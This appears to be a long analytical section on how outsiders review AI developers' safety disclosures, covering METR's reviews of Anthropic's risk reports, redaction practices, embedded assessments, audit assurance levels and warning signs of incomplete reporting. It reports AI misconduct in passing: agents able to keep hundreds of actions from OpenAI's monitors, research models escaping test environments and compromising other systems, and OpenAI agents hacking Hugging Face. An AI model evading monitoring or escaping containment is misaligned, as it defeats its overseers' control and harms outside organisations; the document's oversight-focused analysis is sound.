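Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

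The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same overall conclusion as METR while trusting the monitoring too much. That error will matter more as models improve, because the argument will depend less on their limited capabilities and more on the safeguards.

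A claim-to-evidence map would list the missing examples as evidence against the claim about monitoring, even though they didn't refute the claim that the overall risk was low. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since examples of weak monitoring could help a person or a model evade it. But Anthropic could have published the conclusion the examples supported.

In its review, METR could notice what Anthropic had removed from the public version, but not what Anthropic had left out of the internal one.

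Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It saw a private version of the report and extensive other data. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

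The study METR published alongside this, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, had far larger gaps. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

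Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended these redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Both reasons are plausible, but because both favor withholding the details, readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have done so for safety alone.

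### Who controls what outsiders publish

The November study depended on access that few outsiders get. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting such assessments in 2026. Evaluators who see more can publish a smaller share of what they know, so the terms of publication matter more.

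These terms have varied widely. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks studying OpenAI's code and documents and interviewing about a dozen of its staff. Their full report was 61 pages. They agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

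| Review | What the evaluators saw | Company's rights | What readers could learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Unredacted report and private answers | Redact or veto | Whether there were any; METR reworded one minor point |
| OpenAI's monitoring, July–August 2026 | Code, settings, documents and staff | Redact; summary only | Nothing, because the evaluators could not disclose them |
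| Anthropic's misalignment argument, October 2026 | Internal report only | Redact or veto | That there were none |
| Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Internal data, scores of unreleased models and staff | Redact non-public information | That there were many, and which conclusions depended on them |

The OpenAI terms were the worst for readers, who couldn't tell whether the summary was complete. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

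A veto is less harmful if everyone knows that the review is happening. Throughout METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing it, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. Without such an announcement, a developer could commission several reviews and release only the favourable ones. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication, which would create the same problem unless the developer had to disclose the withdrawal.

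They recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer would see each report first and could redact information that met a narrow definition of "sensitive". The evaluator would keep editorial control, make sure the developer didn't remove findings just because they were unfavourable, and state whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. The developer would then publish its plan for responding to the recommendations.

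Developers reasonably worry that under this arrangement evaluators might take secrets to a competitor, or a court might order evaluators to hand over what they know, as happened with a security consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, screening of anything that leaves the building, and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. They also acknowledge that as long as assessments are voluntary, a developer that allows them takes on legal and reputational risks that its less open competitors avoid.

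Keeping the evidence on the developer's premises also reduces the chance that someone will steal it from the evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint (a connection point) that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. In the OpenAI exercise, the visitors used laptops or other devices that the company supplied and kept on its premises.

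Editorial control doesn't by itself make an evaluator independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its work still has value despite these ties, since it has published conclusions that Anthropic would not have chosen. But an evaluator that depends on continued access may hesitate to contest a redaction. Letting a government institute see the same evidence would help, because the institute is less likely to need the developer's goodwill.

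### Hiding embarrassment or publishing too much

Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a developer has withheld something because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing. The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. METR judged the five Opus 4.6 redactions reasonable, and the public version of the August report contained unflattering admissions. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses the sections on unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and on a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. But the examples missing from the August report would have made the company's monitoring look worse.

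A developer can have a good reason for every redaction and still leave readers with too favourable an impression. The attester should therefore state whether the withheld evidence strengthens or weakens the public claim. This can usually be done without revealing any details, and it lets readers adjust their confidence even if they never learn the developer's motive.

A developer can release a withheld log later but can't recall a published exploit, which favours caution with details that would help an attacker. But people are deciding now whether to buy or regulate a model, and evidence released a year later will come too late to help them. The developer should therefore publish its conclusion promptly, even if the details have to wait.

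The public summary of the OpenAI exercise disclosed a serious flaw in monitoring without giving instructions for exploiting it. According to the summary, agents could have used an exploit to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

A developer can also decide what it will withhold before it knows the results. In the invented example, the developer could declare that it will keep action logs private and publish every score. If it then withheld a disappointing score, it would have to report a deviation. The declaration couldn't cover dangers that nobody foresaw, so the developer would also need a way to add reasons for withholding later, preferably with the agreement of an outsider who has seen the evidence.

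### Marking a gap in the record

When a developer marks a field "withheld", the record should also give the reason, what the developer has published instead, who has seen the original and when the developer will reconsider. The invented developer's entries might look like this.

| Withheld field | Reason | Published instead | Who has seen it | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of 190 of the 200 tasks | Could leak into training data | Ten tasks drawn at random, without solutions; a description of the rest | Outside auditor: all 200 | 1 February 2028, or when the developer retires the test |
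| Action log | Contains working exploits | Numbers of successes, refusals and attempts that reached a limit | Government institute: complete log | 1 August 2027, or when the affected software is safe |
| Scaffold code | Trade secret | Version, tools and limits | Outside auditor: a demonstration, but not the code | 1 February 2028 |
| Outside company's hacking test | Details could help attackers | Whether the result supports or weakens the developer's claims | Government institute: complete report | 1 August 2027 |

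A developer that reports who has seen a withheld item should also say how much they saw. An auditor who watched a demonstration of a withheld scaffold can confirm that it works, but not that it was the software used in the test. The developer could also publish a salted hash of each withheld file, so that readers can check whether a file released later is the same one.

On the review date, the developer should either publish the field or give a current reason for keeping it private. By August 2027, for example, the makers of the affected software may have fixed most of the flaws in the log. The developer could then release the parts of the log about those flaws and withhold only the exploits that still work.

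Sometimes the reason for withholding a detail is also sensitive. METR found that some of Anthropic's November redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what the company had asked it to remove. The record can then include a statement that the developer has withheld the explanation too, and the name of an independent party that has read both the detail and the explanation.

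## Checking a published disclosure

A developer that does everything described so far publishes a declaration, an inventory, a set of records, a claim-to-evidence map and a list of what it has withheld. Somebody still has to check that these documents agree with one another. The reviewer may be a journalist, an insurer or a regulator's analyst, and often has nothing but the published files. It makes sense to start with the cheap checks:

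1. Compare the model report with the declaration and the inventory.
2. Look for missing fields in the records.
3. Follow the main claims to their evidence.
4. Recompute whatever the published figures allow.
5. Look for outside results.
6. Grade what remains.

### Comparing the report with the plan

In the invented example, the reviewer hashes the declaration with its salt and compares the result with the timestamp receipt, which is dated 11 January 2027, a week before the run. The reviewer then checks each item in the declaration against the record: 200 tasks, ten attempts, safeguards off and a 50% limit. If the developer has reported a deviation, the reviewer only has to judge the reason for it. An unreported deviation is more serious, because either nobody at the company made this comparison or somebody decided not to report the deviation.

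The easiest way to find a gap in the inventory is to check it against numbers that appear elsewhere. Suppose the developer told its preview customers in a notice that the preview checkpoint solved 76 tasks with full elicitation. If the inventory lists only a run of that checkpoint with default settings, at least one run is missing.

The reviewer should also check abandoned runs. The developer kept the partial results from the run that stopped after 30 tasks. If the model solved 19 of those tasks before the harness failed, but only 12 of the same 30 in the full run, the reviewer should ask what changed between the two runs.

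Pressure to release a model can produce such discrepancies without anyone intending to deceive. The essay *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes a hypothetical test planned for ten trials. Technical faults spoil three, leaving seven valid trials, but staff report results over only five because everyone else at the company wants to launch. A reviewer who had the plan would ask about the other two.

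### Finding the gaps that matter

A blank field matters if some plausible entry would change the conclusion. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes several such gaps. Testers may run only part of a benchmark without saying so, usually to save money. SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, has 2,294 tasks, and running an agent on all of them can cost thousands of dollars per model. The reviewer should therefore compare the number of tasks in the record with the size of the full benchmark.

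An online model can also change while keeping the same name, so its score needs a run date. An agent's software environment can likewise change under the same version tag, because anyone who controls the tag can attach it to different contents. A hash of the contents permanently identifies one environment.

### Following the claims

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends two questions from scientific journal clubs: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? A biology paper might claim that a treatment suppresses production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it. But the cells would also contain less if they were breaking the protein down faster.

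The reviewer should start with the claims most people will read, in the press release and the summary, and check whether each one appears in the map. A claim that fails this check may still be true. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for example, concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. That conclusion concerns the argument, so the reviewer should record it separately from any view about the risk itself.

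If the developer cites an outside review, the person checking the disclosure also has to check which draft that review covers. METR (2026) reviewed two drafts of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and explained how its two reviews differed. It expected the public version to match the later draft in content but not word for word, and promised a further review if any change affected its opinions. Without such a promise, a developer could rewrite a report after a favourable review and still quote that review.

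### Recomputing the figures

A reviewer without the logs can still check whether the figures are consistent. One run on 200 tasks can only give a score in steps of half a percentage point. A reported 44.3% would mean the developer had dropped some tasks, averaged several runs or made a mistake.

The invented developer's original record lists 88 solved tasks and an average success rate of 19% over 2,000 attempts, or about 380 successes. Each solved task has between one and ten successes, so the total must be between 88 and 880, and 380 is within that range. A success rate of 3% would be inconsistent with the record, because it would mean only 60 successes for 88 solved tasks.

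The reviewer should also work out how large an error would change the conclusion. The corrected score is 89, and the model would have passed with 86, so three wrongly scored tasks would be enough. Checking a small sample of the log gives little protection against errors on this scale. The harness had originally misjudged five tasks. If an auditor with access to the log had rescored 30 of the 200 tasks at random, there was a 44% chance of missing all five:

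(170/200) × (169/199) × (168/198) × (167/197) × (166/196) ≈ 0.44

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have needed to rescore about 90 tasks. When a result is this close to the limit, rescoring the whole test is probably worth the effort.

### Outside results and grades

The reviewer can search for outside results in shared databases, government institutes' reports and evaluators' own publications. They will often find none, because almost every pairing of model and benchmark in the Evaluation Cards audit had only one reporter.

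Results from a developer's earlier reports may not be comparable with new ones. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare new scores directly with those in its previous system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. A trend across several reports may therefore reflect changes in the test. The comparison scores that the developer publishes beside the new result are a better guide.

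The reviewer then grades each main claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or impossible to judge from public material. Without the fourth grade, a claim whose evidence is too dangerous to publish would look the same as one with no evidence. Two people should grade independently and write down their reasons, because most borderline cases depend on how each grader interprets the rules.

### How three developers' reports scored

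*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* is the most careful grading of developers' reports so far. It applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025. Two analysts scored most tests separately, but only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report because time was short. The table shows the best-documented tests in each report.

| Report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
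|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Part of LAB-Bench, on laboratory biology | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions; questions related to weapons | 5 of 19 (26%) |

The denominators differ because some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test. Coverage also varied within a single report. The o3 report met only 8 of 22 criteria on another biological test.

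Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one of the three reports, so a developer could have done much better than any of them by combining the best practices of all three. For example, only Google's report gave confidence intervals on the virology questions, but it lacked the human scores that OpenAI's and Anthropic's included.

No report met the other seven criteria, which included giving an example question and describing elicitation in full. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge and gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Publishing one question with its most sensitive words removed would have shown them which, with little risk of contaminating later models' training data.

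These scores cover past reports, so they don't rank developers' current disclosures. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the developers weren't trying to meet it. The researchers had chosen companies that were unusually open, which suggests that typical reports at the time contained less. All three graders had helped to write the standard, so others might apply it differently. The graders had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but there appears to be no published STREAM grading of a later report to confirm this.

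### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which to cite. They scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks, giving each field 0 if it was absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if disclosed.

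| Field | Agent benchmarks (average) | Older benchmarks (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Whole paper | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers reported the tokens, time or money used to run the model, so readers couldn't tell whether a result came from a single attempt or a search through a thousand. None identified its software environment by a hash, either.

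The agent papers' average is lower because of their scores on benchmark details, cost and failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi partly attribute the lower average to the harness field, which applies only to agents, but by their own figures the agent papers scored higher on that field than they did overall. Removing it would lower their average to about 0.36.

The audit had one scorer, so the scores for individual papers are less reliable than the general pattern. SWE-bench and AgentBench both reported the decoding method and a single attempt per task, and both omitted the software that ran the open models, but SWE-bench got 0.5 for its settings and AgentBench got 1. Giving SWE-bench the higher mark would raise its total from 0.20 to 0.30 but barely change the group average. The sample was also small, and two of the agent scores were based on an abstract and a code repository because the full text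 failed to load.

Every zero in the audit was for an omission, not a false statement. The auditors therefore think software that records the settings automatically would help more than stricter peer review. But they ran no models, so they had little chance of detecting an invented result.

### What documents cannot settle

All these checks assume that the files are genuine and record the important events. Holz's *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?* describes a case where outsiders could check neither assumption. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

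Testing the released model doesn't solve this problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on things no benchmark measures, such as whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo is taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if developers agreed, but that interest doesn't weaken its point about timing.

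*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify developers' claims using deep access to non-public information. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The model through an online connection; company documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
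| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Models without safeguards; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
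| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, as far as the checks can reach | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware |

They call the cost estimates highly uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest, after much more research.

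In the invented example, an AAL-1 auditor would largely take the developer's word that nobody had run the 200 tasks before the declaration. An AAL-2 auditor could reproduce some of the tests and might notice that staff had picked the best results, but would probably miss a sustained effort to hide an earlier run. The audit Illinois requires is narrower and covers only whether a developer has complied with the law.

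An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI developers, and would gain work from the proposal.

### From access to evidence

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The main objection is that giving evaluators access does not by itself provide evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this objection and discusses how to make the results of that access useful.

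If a model report says that experts spent three weeks inside the company, readers learn about the developer's openness but not about its model. The visit provides evidence about the model when the experts publish what they tested, what they found and what they could not examine. Even then, the results may not apply to other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative about settings that weren't tested.

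The reviewer should also record the access that evaluators received, not the access the company promised. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an embedded assessment should cover at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. A reviewer can compare any embedded assessment with that list.

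The evaluator's independence needs checking too. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations, called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Cooling-off periods, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, would help with this. AEF-1 also can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back, and that incentive will remain as long as developers choose their own evaluators.

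*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

### Whether disclosure improves conduct

Supporters of disclosure usually expect it to change what developers do as well as what readers know. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify three gaps that can prevent this. They studied rules on training data, so their findings apply to evaluations only by analogy.

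The specification gap is the difference between a policy's goal and what it requires companies to disclose. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to state whether their training data includes personal information, but individuals can't learn from that statement whether the data includes theirs. Similarly, a law meant to inform the public about dangerous abilities may require only a summary that leaves out the number of attempts.

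The enforcement gap is the lack of a way to check compliance with the rule. Shen and colleagues distinguish checking that a developer used the data it disclosed from checking that it disclosed all the data it used. The second is much harder because an outsider has to know what to look for. A reviewer of evaluations has the same difficulty, since they can repeat a listed test but can't search for an unlisted one.

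The impact gap remains even when a disclosure is complete and accurate, because readers may not understand the disclosure or be able to act on it. The paper cites an earlier analysis of 18 transparency policies, which found that poor information and loopholes often made public disclosures ineffective or counterproductive.

Better verification could create misplaced trust. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) examine cryptographic and statistical methods for proving claims about AI. They argue that these methods rely on simplified versions of real governance problems, and that dishonest developers can exploit what the simplification leaves out. For example, a valid timestamp receipt may convince readers that a test was fair, although it can't rule out an earlier private run. Paris and colleagues want to combine technical and non-technical methods. A reviewer can reduce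 misplaced trust by writing beside each successful check exactly what it proves.

Medicine has the longest record with reporting checklists. In a Cochrane review, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) combined 50 evaluations of CONSORT, the checklist for clinical trials, covering more than 16,000 trials. In journals that endorsed CONSORT, 45% of trials adequately described how researchers kept upcoming treatment assignments secret, compared with 22% in other journals. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 measures of complete reporting, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Few evaluations adjusted for other differences between the journals, and better journals may both endorse checklists and attract better papers.

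CONSORT probably improved reporting, though more than half of the trials in endorsing journals still omitted that basic detail. It did much less to stop researchers from changing their planned outcomes. All five journals in the COMPare project endorsed CONSORT, yet the project found serious discrepancies in most of the trials it checked. An AI disclosure standard might likewise make records fuller without making developers much more careful, unless somebody compares the records with the plans and the developer faces consequences for any discrepancies.

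### Warning signs

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so a reviewer should treat it as a reason to ask the developer a question.

| Warning sign | What it may mean | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The score is impossible for the stated number of tasks | The developer dropped tasks or combined runs | A typing or rounding error |
| The report covers fewer runs than the plan | Staff discarded unwelcome results | Technical faults spoiled some runs |
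| The pass mark first appears beside the result | The developer chose it after seeing the score | An auditor holds an earlier declaration |
| A claim in the press release is missing from the map | Nobody checked the evidence for it | Someone shortened a claim that is in the map |
| The comparison models change from test to test | The developer picked rivals that its model beats | Comparable scores don't exist for every model |
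| An older model's score comes from an earlier report | The test or grader has since changed | The developer confirmed that the conditions were the same |
| The record omits cost and the number of attempts | A high score took many tries, or a low one reflects a small budget | The harness didn't save them |
| The developer marks many settings "unknown" in its own recent test | It is avoiding inconvenient entries | Its logging software failed |
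| An outside review covers an earlier draft | The reviewer never saw the published claim | Only the wording has changed |
| Most redactions concern one claim | The withheld evidence weakens that claim | That subject is the most dangerous to describe |
| The inventory contains no failed or abandoned runs | The developer left some out | It ran only a few simple tests |
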